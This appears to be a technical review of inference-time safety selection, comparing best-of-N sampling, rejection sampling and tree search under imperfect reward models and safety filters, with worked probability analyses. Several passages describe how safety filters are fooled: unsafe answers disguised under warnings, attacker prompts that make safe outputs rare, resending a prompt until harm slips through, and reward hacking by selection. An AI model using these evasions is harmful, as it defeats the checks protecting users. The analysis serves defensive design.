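# What it costs to find safe outputs with an imperfect reward model: best-of-N sampling and tree search compared

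## Generating, scoring and choosing outputs at inference time

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software running it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. A developer with a way to score answers can generate several and return one that scores well. Researchers call this *inference-time alignment*, where inference means running a trained model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines it as improving a model's behaviour with sampled outputs and a reward signal, without updating the model's parameters.

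Each extra candidate takes more computation, because the model has to generate it and a separate scorer has to check it. The amount needed to find a safe answer depends on how often the model produces safe answers and how often the scorer is wrong. If the scorer is faulty, more computation can even lead to a worse answer.

### Why select when one could retrain

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, give the usual case for selection, which is that further training is expensive and usually has to be repeated for a new objective, while selection can serve different objectives with the same model. Developers can also use selection without access to a model's parameters, as long as they can draw outputs from it and score them. But training is a large one-time expense, while selection adds computation to every prompt, so a heavily used service has more reason to train.

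Selection can be combined with safety training, since the model that generates the candidates may already be safety-trained but still produce some unsafe answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-5. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 85% for the older o3. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models sets of five wordings of the same ambiguous request. On average, 53% of these sets drew only safe answers, 21% drew only unsafe ones and 25% drew a mixture. Selection can improve safety only when the candidates are mixed. The evidence is indirect, because the test varied the wording instead of drawing repeatedly from one prompt, but it suggests that a safe candidate will be hard to find for some requests.

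### The base policy and the scorers

The model that generates the candidates is the *base policy*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) write it as pi_ref in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, and pi_ref(y | x) is the probability that it produces output y given prompt x. Each output has a *true reward*, which is the quality or safety that people care about, such as whether a proof is correct or whether an answer would help someone commit a crime. Nobody can observe the true reward when choosing an output, so the choice has to rest on a substitute.

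One substitute is a *reward model*, a learned model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a number r(x, y). Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one as better. For a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss falls as the better answer's score rises relative to the worse one's. The trained model's scores estimate which answer people would prefer, and they can be very inaccurate for answers unlike those in the training pairs.

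A *safety filter* accepts or rejects each output. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) treat each output as either truly safe or unsafe, and the filter as a learned score g(x, y) between 0 and 1. The filter accepts an output when g(x, y) ≥ b, a threshold that the developer sets. A higher b makes the filter stricter.

Experimenters cannot observe true safety either, so the rates they report depend on a judge. Wachi and colleagues filtered answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and then used a different classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, to decide which accepted answers were unsafe. Such judges are imperfect. On ambiguous prompts, the grading model of Uppaal and colleagues differed from human raters by an average of 0.78 points on a harm scale from 0 to 3, while the human raters differed from one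 another by 0.56.

A *verifier* is anything that scores or checks outputs, including unit tests for code and language models prompted to act as judges. Most verifiers work on finished outputs, but a *process reward model* scores unfinished ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) contrasts it with the *outcome reward model*, which gives one score to the whole response.

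A reward model trained on whole answers can still be run on partial ones. Xie and colleagues tested this by cutting pairs of answers short and checking whether the beginning of the better answer still scored higher than the beginning of the worse one. It did in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors are unavoidable, since five tokens seldom reveal how an answer will turn out.

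### Three ways to choose

Take the prompt *How do I set off fireworks from a safe distance?*, a milder relative of a test prompt in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. Suppose the base policy tends to produce four kinds of output:

- a *kit answer*, which recommends a certified firing system, the maker's stated distances and a call to the local fire authority;
- a *refusal*, which says "I can't help with that" and stops;
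- a *wiring plan*, with batteries and currents that would set off a bomb just as well;
- a *disguised plan*, the same wiring plan under a page of safety warnings.

**Best-of-N** draws N complete outputs independently from the base policy, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 4, it returns one output and discards the other three.

**Rejection sampling** draws outputs one at a time and returns the first that passes a check. If the first draw is the wiring plan, which fails, and the second is the refusal, which passes, the user gets the refusal. The number of draws varies from prompt to prompt, so a practical system needs a limit on draws and a fallback when it reaches that limit, such as returning nothing.

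**Tree search** generates several continuations of a partial output, scores them, and extends the promising ones, so it can abandon a low-scoring output after a sentence without generating the rest. The common forms are beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial outputs at every step, and Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to branches it left earlier.

### Safe, and safe and useful

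Whether an output counts as safe depends on a written policy. OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour mostly sorted prompts, and the model refused the bad ones. The newer policy that Yuan and colleagues describe looks at the output and asks whether it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. By that standard a refusal passes, because it contains nothing that anyone could misuse. Wachi and colleagues likewise do not count it as a safety failure when a system returns nothing. (A policy could fault a refusal to someone who needs first aid, so refusals count as safe usually and not always.)

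A system that refuses everything is then perfectly safe but useless. To account for this, Yuan and colleagues grade the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal graded 1. Their training reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. The wiring plan scores zero because it is unsafe, the bare refusal scores low because it does not help, and only something like the kit answer scores well.

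Uppaal and colleagues used a similar product to test 20 models in July 2026. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56 out of 1, and the average over all 20 was 0.42. Openly malicious prompts lower these averages because they leave little room for help, but on ambiguous prompts the averages were still only 0.63 and 0.48. Outright refusals of ambiguous prompts were extremely rare, so over-caution was not the main reason for the low scores. Vagueness did not make an answer safe, as graders judged 58% of high-level answers to the original risky question unsafe, against 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task and then addressed that task concretely.

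Finding a safe output can take far less compute than finding one that is both safe and useful. Suppose the base policy answers the fireworks prompt with a refusal 60% of the time, the kit answer 10% of the time and something unsafe the remaining 30%. With a perfect check, finding a safe output takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, draws on average, while finding one that is also useful takes 1/0.1, or 10. A claim that a method finds safe outputs with little compute is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether refusals counted as safe.

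The same trade-off applies to selection rules. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling with separate helpfulness and harm scores and a weight on harm. If the weight is too small, the selected outputs break the safety limit, while a weight larger than needed to meet the limit reduces helpfulness unnecessarily.

### Counting the cost

The simplest way to measure compute is to count complete samples. Huang, Block and colleagues count the outputs that a method draws and scores, so they can prove results about compute without knowing the model's size. Counting samples ignores output length and has no natural way to count a draft that tree search abandons halfway, but counting generated tokens accounts for both.

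Floating-point operations (FLOPs, the elementary arithmetic steps a processor performs) also take the size of the model into account. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) uses a standard approximation for one sample:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × (input tokens + output tokens).

An 8-billion-parameter model that reads a 100-token prompt and writes a 400-token answer thus performs about 8 trillion operations. For one model on one task, total generation FLOPs grow in proportion to the number of samples, so ranking methods by FLOPs or by samples gives the same order. The rankings can differ once the compute used to check outputs is included.

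Checking outputs can take very little compute time or more than all the other steps combined. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) timed a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems, using a single GPU. It compared a small scorer of 1.5 billion parameters, which reads a solution and outputs a number, with a large verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

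| Seconds per problem | 1 sample | 4 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the solutions | 273.1 | 288.4 | 1434.0 |
| Scoring them with the small scorer | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.66 |
| Checking each one twice with written reasoning | 552.0 | 656.6 | 3423.7 |

Generating four samples takes roughly four times the tokens and FLOPs of generating one, but only 6% more time, because the processor generates them in parallel. Scoring 32 samples with the small scorer adds 2.0% to the FLOPs of generation and 0.1% to the time. The verifier that writes out its reasoning uses over 50% more FLOPs than generation, even when it checks each solution only once.

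Those percentages do not apply to every safety system. Wachi and colleagues generated answers with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtered them with an 8-billion-parameter model and ranked those that passed with another 7-billion-parameter model. By the approximation above, the two checks can take about twice as many operations as generating the answers. They need not take twice as long, because a reward model processes a finished sequence in a single pass, whereas generation proceeds token by token (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

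Comparisons that include tree search should count verifier calls separately. Best-of-N calls the verifier once per complete output. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search choosing among K possible next tokens normally needs K calls per step. Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can therefore differ widely in FLOPs. They can also differ in waiting time, because beam search must synchronize its branches before comparing them. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) counts this delay separately from tokens.

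Prices can also change which method ranks best. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared rules for spending a fixed budget on programming problems. Always sampling from the strongest model was best when the price per token was flat or grew with the square root of the model's size. Under the other prices Iyengar tried, this rule fell 0.9 percentage points short of the best allocation.

### Two ways a verifier errs

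A filter can accept an unsafe output or reject a safe one. Its *true acceptance rate* tau is the share of safe outputs it accepts, and its *false acceptance rate* f is the share of unsafe outputs it accepts. A perfect filter has tau = 1 and f = 0.

Real safety filters miss some unsafe answers and wrongly flag some safe ones, at rates that vary from filter to filter. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on BeaverTails, a public safety benchmark. Llama Guard 3 caught 79% of the unsafe answers within their first six sentences and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. WildGuard, another open filter, caught 93% and wrongly flagged 24%. The filters rechecked each answer as it grew, which gave them more chances to flag a safe answer than a single check at the end would. The false alarm rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in best-of-N, where the filter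 checks only finished answers.

The filter's false acceptances limit safety, and drawing more outputs does not fix them. If the filter accepts the disguised plan because the plan includes a page of warnings, it will do so every time the plan is drawn. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates can reduce safety further, because the search may select outputs that the reward model overrates (*reward hacking*).

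False rejections mostly add computation. A filter that rejects half of all safe outputs doubles the average number of draws needed to get a safe one through. A developer can often make accepted outputs safer by raising the threshold b, which lowers both f and tau and so requires more draws. Raising b does not filter out unsafe outputs that also score above the new threshold.

It also fails when the rejections are lopsided. A filter that reacts to the word "ignite" might reject every kit answer and pass only refusals, which would make the outputs less useful. It fails again when the budget is tight. Iyengar studied software agents whose proposed fixes were filtered by a verifier. With a single attempt per problem, filtering lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt. The study's allocation method worked best with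 no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

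## Sampling until a check passes: how many samples, and how safe the result

Rejection sampling is the easiest selection method to analyse, because each sample either passes the check or fails it. The expected number of samples and the safety of the result depend on three probabilities: p, the chance that the base policy produces a safe output for the prompt; tau, the chance that the check accepts a safe output; and f, the chance that it accepts an unsafe one. With a perfect check, tau is 1 and f is 0, so every accepted output is safe and the expected number of samples depends only on p.

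### How many draws a perfect check needs

If the draws are independent, all N of them are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is safe is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A perfect check finds a safe output whenever the N draws include one, so coverage is also the probability of success.

To keep the probability of failure below some small δ, N has to be large enough that (1 − p)^N ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is close to p, so

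N ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For p = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the approximation gives 46 draws and the exact formula gives 44. Halving p roughly doubles N. Cutting the chance of failure by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%, also only doubles N, because ln(10,000) is twice ln(100).

A sampler that stops at the first safe output usually needs far fewer draws than this. It makes draw k + 1 only if the first k draws all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. Summing these probabilities over all k gives an average of 1/p draws. At p = 0.1 that is 10 draws, or 9.9 if the sampler gives up after 44. A system that always generates 44 candidates uses compute on all of them, but it can generate them in parallel, so it may answer sooner.

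On some prompts p is so low that neither approach is practical. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) tested three models that reason about images and text on adversarial inputs. At an intermediate point in the reasoning, the experimenters sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the one with the highest safety score. The result stayed below their safety threshold. If p were even 1%, 20 samples would include a safe one 18% of the time. When they inserted a safety-related token before sampling, two candidates could be enough. The models could continue safely, but the adversarial input had made safe continuations very improbable. In such cases, changing what the model generates can take much less compute than continuing to sample from the same distribution.

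### Why an average over prompts misleads

Because p varies from prompt to prompt, putting its average into the coverage formula overestimates coverage. Iyengar gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answers correctly in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem had p = 0.27, ten tries would cover 1 − 0.73^10, or 96% of problems. Calculating coverage from each problem's own solve rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

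Using the average p can only underestimate the failure rate, because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p. Once N is moderately large, raising p on an easy prompt barely changes its chance of success, while a hard prompt can still fail on every draw. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. If every prompt had p = 0.5, seven draws would give 99% coverage. With the even spread, the average failure rate after N draws is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 99% takes 99 draws.

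How fast the average failure rate falls depends on how many prompts have p close to zero. Iyengar shows that if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(α−1), the average failure rate falls in proportion to N^(−α). The even spread is the case α = 1. At α = 0.5, cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) derives the same kind of power law for a simplified linear model with a perfect verifier. In that model, more training data makes failures fall faster with the number of tries, up to a limit set by the hardest inputs.

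These results come from mathematics problems and an idealised model, but answers to safety prompts also vary between draws. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) resampled answers to the same prompts and recorded how often they flipped between refusing and complying. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and 7.8% at temperature 0, which is meant to make the model pick the most probable token. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt in safety tests. Three samples can show what a model usually does, but they often miss rarer failures. If a prompt has p = 0.9, all three answers will be safe 73% of the time.

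### When the check makes mistakes

With an imperfect filter, a draw can pass in two ways. It can be safe and accepted, which happens with probability

a = tau × p,

or it can be unsafe and accepted, with probability f(1 − p). The total chance that a draw passes is

s = a + f(1 − p).

The sampler returns a safe output on draw k if the filter rejected the first k − 1 draws and draw k is both safe and accepted. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding it up over k = 1 to N gives the probability of returning a safe output within N draws:

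S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted outputs that are truly safe, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the filter accepts at least one of the N samples, which approaches 1 as N grows. S_N therefore approaches but never exceeds a/s, the *precision ceiling*.

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds for a system that draws all N candidates at once and returns a random one of those that pass. The proof gives each candidate a random arrival time, so picking a random accepted candidate is the same as picking the first accepted candidate to arrive, which is what rejection sampling does. The formula does not hold for a system that returns the highest-scoring candidate, because accepted candidates are then no longer equally likely to be returned.

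The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds. Among accepted outputs, the ratio of unsafe to safe is

f(1 − p) / (tau × p) = (f/tau) × (1 − p)/p.

The last fraction is the odds of an unsafe output before filtering. The filter multiplies those odds by f/tau, however many candidates the system draws. Wachi and colleagues ran a simulation in which 39% of candidates were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. One accepted candidate in 40 was therefore unsafe. When the system chose at random among the accepted candidates, the rate of unsafe outputs stayed near 1 in 40 as the number of candidates rose to 8,192.

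If the sampler never gives up, it needs 1/s draws on average. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) and *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both derive this result. Raising the false acceptance rate f also raises s, so the sampler stops sooner, but only because it accepts more unsafe outputs. A low average number of draws is therefore not evidence that a filter works well.

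### One filter on two prompts

A filter that accepts 95% of safe outputs and 5% of unsafe ones multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

On an ordinary prompt with p = 0.999, the odds that an output is unsafe are 1 to 999 before filtering. After filtering, about 5 in 100,000 accepted outputs are unsafe.

Now suppose an attacker words a prompt so that only 10% of outputs are safe. The odds that an output is unsafe are 9 to 1 before filtering and 9 to 19 after, so 32% of accepted outputs are unsafe. The sampler needs 7.1 draws on average, fewer than the 10 it would need with a perfect check, because it often stops on an unsafe output.

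For 99% of accepted outputs to be safe on the attacked prompt, the filter has to lower the odds of an unsafe output from 9:1 to 1:99, so f/tau can be at most 1/891. With tau still at 0.95, f has to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The average number of draws then rises only to 10.4, so nearly all of the difficulty is in building such a filter.

Actual filters are far from that. Yu and colleagues measured error rates that put f/tau at about 0.09 for WildGuard and 0.23 for Llama Guard 3. At p = 0.1, 45% and 68% of accepted outputs would be unsafe, respectively, though this is only a rough guide to how the filters would do on complete answers to attacked prompts. Wachi and colleagues measured the unsafe share directly on harmful prompts. Of the answers that Llama Guard 3 accepted on a single draw, their second classifier judged 9.1% unsafe.

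An attack can also change f. In the fireworks example, suppose the filter always rejects the plain wiring plan and always accepts the disguised plan. If a fifth of the unsafe outputs are disguised plans, f is 20%. If an attacker gets the model to disguise all of them, f becomes 100%, even though the filter is unchanged. A filter's error rates depend on the mix of outputs, so a developer who measured f on ordinary traffic may be badly wrong about f under attack. The calculation above held f at 5% on both prompts, which may be too generous.

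It is also hard to confirm that f is as low as 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test on 3,000 independently drawn unsafe outputs would still show no false acceptances 5% of the time. Finding none in a few hundred examples is therefore very weak evidence that a filter meets the 99% target on attacked prompts.

### What a stricter threshold can achieve

A higher threshold lowers both tau and f, so it makes the accepted outputs safer only if f falls by a larger factor than tau.

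Suppose a stricter setting lowers tau from 0.95 to 0.5. Reaching 99% safety on the attacked prompt then requires an f of at most 0.056% and takes about 20 draws on average. Rejecting half of the safe outputs is acceptable if the stricter setting also rejects almost all of the unsafe ones. Whether it does depends on how well the reward model separates the two at the very highest scores, where there are few examples to learn from.

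Dorner and colleagues describe the trade-off with the verifier's ROC curve, which plots tau against f for every possible threshold. The strictest thresholds lie near the origin, where both rates are close to zero. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, the share of safe outputs under ever stricter thresholds approaches

m × p / (m × p + 1 − p).

For 99% safety on the attacked prompt, m must be at least 891. If some unsafe outputs score as high as the best safe ones, the slope is finite and no threshold gives perfect safety. If some threshold rejects every unsafe output but accepts some safe ones, using it guarantees a safe output after a finite expected number of samples.

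Experiments with few samples cannot show which of these cases applies, because their results depend on the curve at lenient thresholds, while the eventual accuracy depends on the opposite end. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy observed up to any compute budget is compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot decline with more compute, but it could still stay the same, rise to 100%, or end anywhere in between.

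They checked the theory on grade-school and competition mathematics. For a small set of problems, they sampled 1,000 answers per problem, estimated the ROC curves from the verifiers' scores, and predicted how accuracy would change with compute. The predictions closely matched the measurements. Across the full grade-school test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low compute and clearly different accuracy only at higher compute. A developer comparing two safety filters on a few samples could likewise see no difference and pick the worse one.

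Iyengar gives a bound that helps explain this. Over N draws, false acceptances lower the probability of success by at most N × f × (1 − p), compared with a filter with the same tau and no false acceptances. When N × f is small, the two filters have almost the same probability of success.

### Unit tests as an imperfect check

Programming tasks are a good test of these ideas, because researchers can check a program with a few unit tests and then establish its correctness with many more. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did this with models that are now old, on short Python tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then used the many additional tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to determine whether the programs that passed were correct. They used at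 least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

The false acceptances were often ordinary bugs. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote a program that also converted them to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the precision ceiling was below the single-try accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so they could not match it with any number of samples. The pattern was stronger when the analysis covered only tasks with poor tests.

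Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong acceptances. A correct program earned 1 point, finding no passing program earned 0, and a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points. Even with no penalty for computation, the best limit on the number of samples was often below 10. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The best limit varied a good deal between models, and for some it was much higher when the penalty was small. The researchers could not explain that difference.

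It may seem strange that more draws should do harm here, when a/s does not change with N. For a single task it does not. But the tasks that are still unsolved after several draws are mostly hard ones, where p is low and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two kinds of task and values based on Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have p = 0.87, while hard ones have p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following results:

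| Attempt | Chance that a task still unsolved is easy | Chance that a program accepted now is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |

If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a correct one, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, so the system should stop after two. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt is not worth making.

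In October 2026, Iyengar re-examined the link between a model's ability and false acceptances, using the 2024 samples and programs for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Iyengar measured f itself, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it was higher for stronger models. On HumanEval+, f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with ability across 17 models was 0.97. On MBPP+, the correlation was 0.95 across 10 models. The three models tested on CodeContests ranked in the same order by f as by ability.

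This is compatible with the 2024 finding, although the two seem opposed. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, so a larger share of their wrong programs pass, but they also write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, a strong one has p = 0.87 and f = 0.31, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's, even though the strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass.

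For verifiers that give a score, the rise in f came from where the threshold was set. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its smaller 8B version gave to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. When each Llama model had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so this fix doesn't work for them.

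A safety filter with an adjustable threshold may behave like the reward models. If it does, a developer who upgrades the base policy and keeps the old threshold will let through a larger share of unsafe outputs, and will need to remeasure the error rates and reset the threshold. The experiment used mathematics problems, so how well this carries over to safety is unknown.

### When nothing passes

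When a sampler reaches its limit on draws and returns nothing, researchers call this *abstention*. In a deployed system it usually takes the form of a standard refusal. The way a study counts abstentions can change its results completely. These are the possible outcomes on the attacked prompt from above, with p = 0.1, tau = 0.95 and f = 0.05:

| Limit on draws | Returns a safe output | Returns an unsafe output | Abstains |
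|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 30.7% | 14.6% | 54.7% |
| 20 | 64.5% | 30.6% | 4.9% |
| 64 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0% |

Iyengar and Dorner and colleagues count an abstention as a failure, which makes sense for mathematics and programming. By that measure, more draws always help, and success on this prompt rises from 9.5% with one draw toward 68%. Wachi and colleagues report the share of returned outputs that are safe, which is 68% at every limit on draws. If an abstention counts as safe, the system is 95.5% safe with one draw, and that rate falls with every additional draw toward the same 68%.

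On a prompt where the filter is unreliable, a system that refuses when no sample passes is therefore safest if it stops sampling early, because extra draws replace refusals with accepted outputs, about a third of which are unsafe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that draws a candidate from a mixture of several models and is likely to accept it only if enough of the models give it a similar probability. It abstains after rejecting a fixed number of candidates. The paper analyses the abstention rate alongside safety, since a system that always abstained would count as safe.

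If most prompts are ordinary, abstaining early leaves few prompts unanswered. Suppose that one prompt in 100 is attacked and the rest have p = 0.999. Among outputs that the filter accepts on the first draw, about 0.05% are unsafe. By the fourth draw, 98% of the prompts still without an answer are attacked, and 28% of the outputs accepted on that draw are unsafe. Stopping after three draws would leave only about one ordinary prompt in 7,600 unanswered, and would lower the chance of an unsafe output on attacked prompts from 32% to 12%.

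Those figures assume that the filter's errors on different draws for the same prompt are independent. If the filter rejects every useful answer to certain harmless prompts, a system with a limit of three will refuse more ordinary users than calculated.

*SafeSpec* (2026) objects to fixed refusals on similar grounds. It says the standard mechanism stops generation when a safety score falls too low and prints a refusal template, with no attempt to recover. Its own method goes back to an earlier step and samples several new continuations, which reduces refusals of harmless requests. This recovers useful answers on prompts where the safety score is reliable, but gives unsafe text more chances to pass where it isn't.

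Other systems return one of the candidates when none passes. In the batched setting that Mukherjee and colleagues analyse, it can be any of them. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) applies a filter at each step of generation and, if every candidate fails, continues with the highest-scoring one. Such a fallback guarantees an output, but it can remove most of the filter's benefit. On the attacked prompt, 99.4% of rejected candidates are unsafe, so with a limit of four draws, returning a random rejected candidate would raise the chance of an unsafe output from 14.6% to 69%. Returning the highest-scoring candidate may be safer, but how much safer depends on how well the filter ranks outputs it has rejected.

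A limit on draws also works only within a single request. *The Instability of Safety* points out that an attacker can resend the same prompt until a harmful answer appears. With a limit of three draws and a refusal as fallback, each attempt on the attacked prompt has a 12% chance of an unsafe output, and 20 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one. To keep the benefit of giving up early, a service has to detect repeated requests or limit how often a user can make them.

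## Picking the highest score: why best-of-N gets worse when N is too large

In best-of-N, an unsafe output that the reward model badly overrates outscores every other candidate whenever it is drawn, and a larger N makes drawing it more likely. Rejection sampling treats all passing outputs the same, so on a single prompt, drawing more outputs does not change how often it accepts an unsafe one.

In the fireworks example, suppose that one output in 1,000 is the disguised plan, that its page of warnings earns it the highest score, and that the reward model ranks all other outputs correctly. A single draw is the plan 0.1% of the time. Best-of-N returns the plan if it appears among the N draws, which happens 9.5% of the time at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because the reward model would still order 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

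### Why the winner tends to be overrated

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the reward model has often overrated the output with the highest score.

Overrating does not by itself make a larger N harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, where an output's score is its true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both have normal distributions. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, an extra

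Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true reward. If X and Z both have a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is one half. The best of 100 outputs scores about 3.5 points above average, but its true reward is only 1.8 above average. That is less than the score suggests, but more than the 1.1 that the best of 10 achieves, and the best of 1,000 reaches 2.3.

More sampling does harm when large overestimates are more common than large true rewards at the very top of the scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a condition for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w, and both are normal. If μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. The higher average of the right answers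 decides the outcome when N is small, and the wider spread of the wrong answers decides it when N is large. The best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With σ_c = 1, σ_w = 1.5 and means 2 points apart, N* is about 3,000. With means 1 point apart, it is about 7. A right answer outscores a wrong one 87% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so a moderate difference in pairwise accuracy can mean a very large difference in how many samples are useful. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the N with the highest accuracy.

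If the scores of right and wrong answers are equally spread out, more sampling keeps helping, but very slowly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses a case where right answers score one point higher on average and all scores have the same normal error. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, each extra point on the winning score multiplies the odds that the winner is right by e (about 2.7). Starting from N = 100, raising the winning score by one point takes roughly 20 times as many samples.

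### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

Human judgements are too expensive to collect for tens of thousands of outputs, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, selected outputs with the small models, and then measured the outputs' true reward with the large one. True reward rose with N and then fell. The results fit

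true reward gained = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the base policy normally produces. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward fell more slowly. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after the extra length has stopped improving the answer.

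More preference data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward. The gain at that N grew roughly as √(ln M). In their theoretical model, doubling the gain requires raising M to about its fourth power. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted the data almost as well as √(ln M), so the exact formula is uncertain, but √M fitted far worse.

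### A formal definition

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any selection method with a setting θ, such as N, where raising θ increases both the average score and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a value θ† such that every larger θ gives a higher average score but a lower average true reward than θ† does. They call the largest such θ† the *hacking threshold*.

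To analyse best-of-N, they replace each score with its percentile u among the base policy's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, best-of-N achieves

∫₀¹ r(u) × N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the factor N u^(N−1) puts nearly all of the weight on the highest percentiles, so an error confined to the top few percent of scores can decide the result. Khalaf and colleagues showed this with 60,000 answers to one prompt. They set the score equal to the true reward except among the top scores, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The winner's true reward rose with N and then fell. If the reversed region is the top 5%, the winner comes from it 51% of the time at N = 14 and 92% at N = 50.

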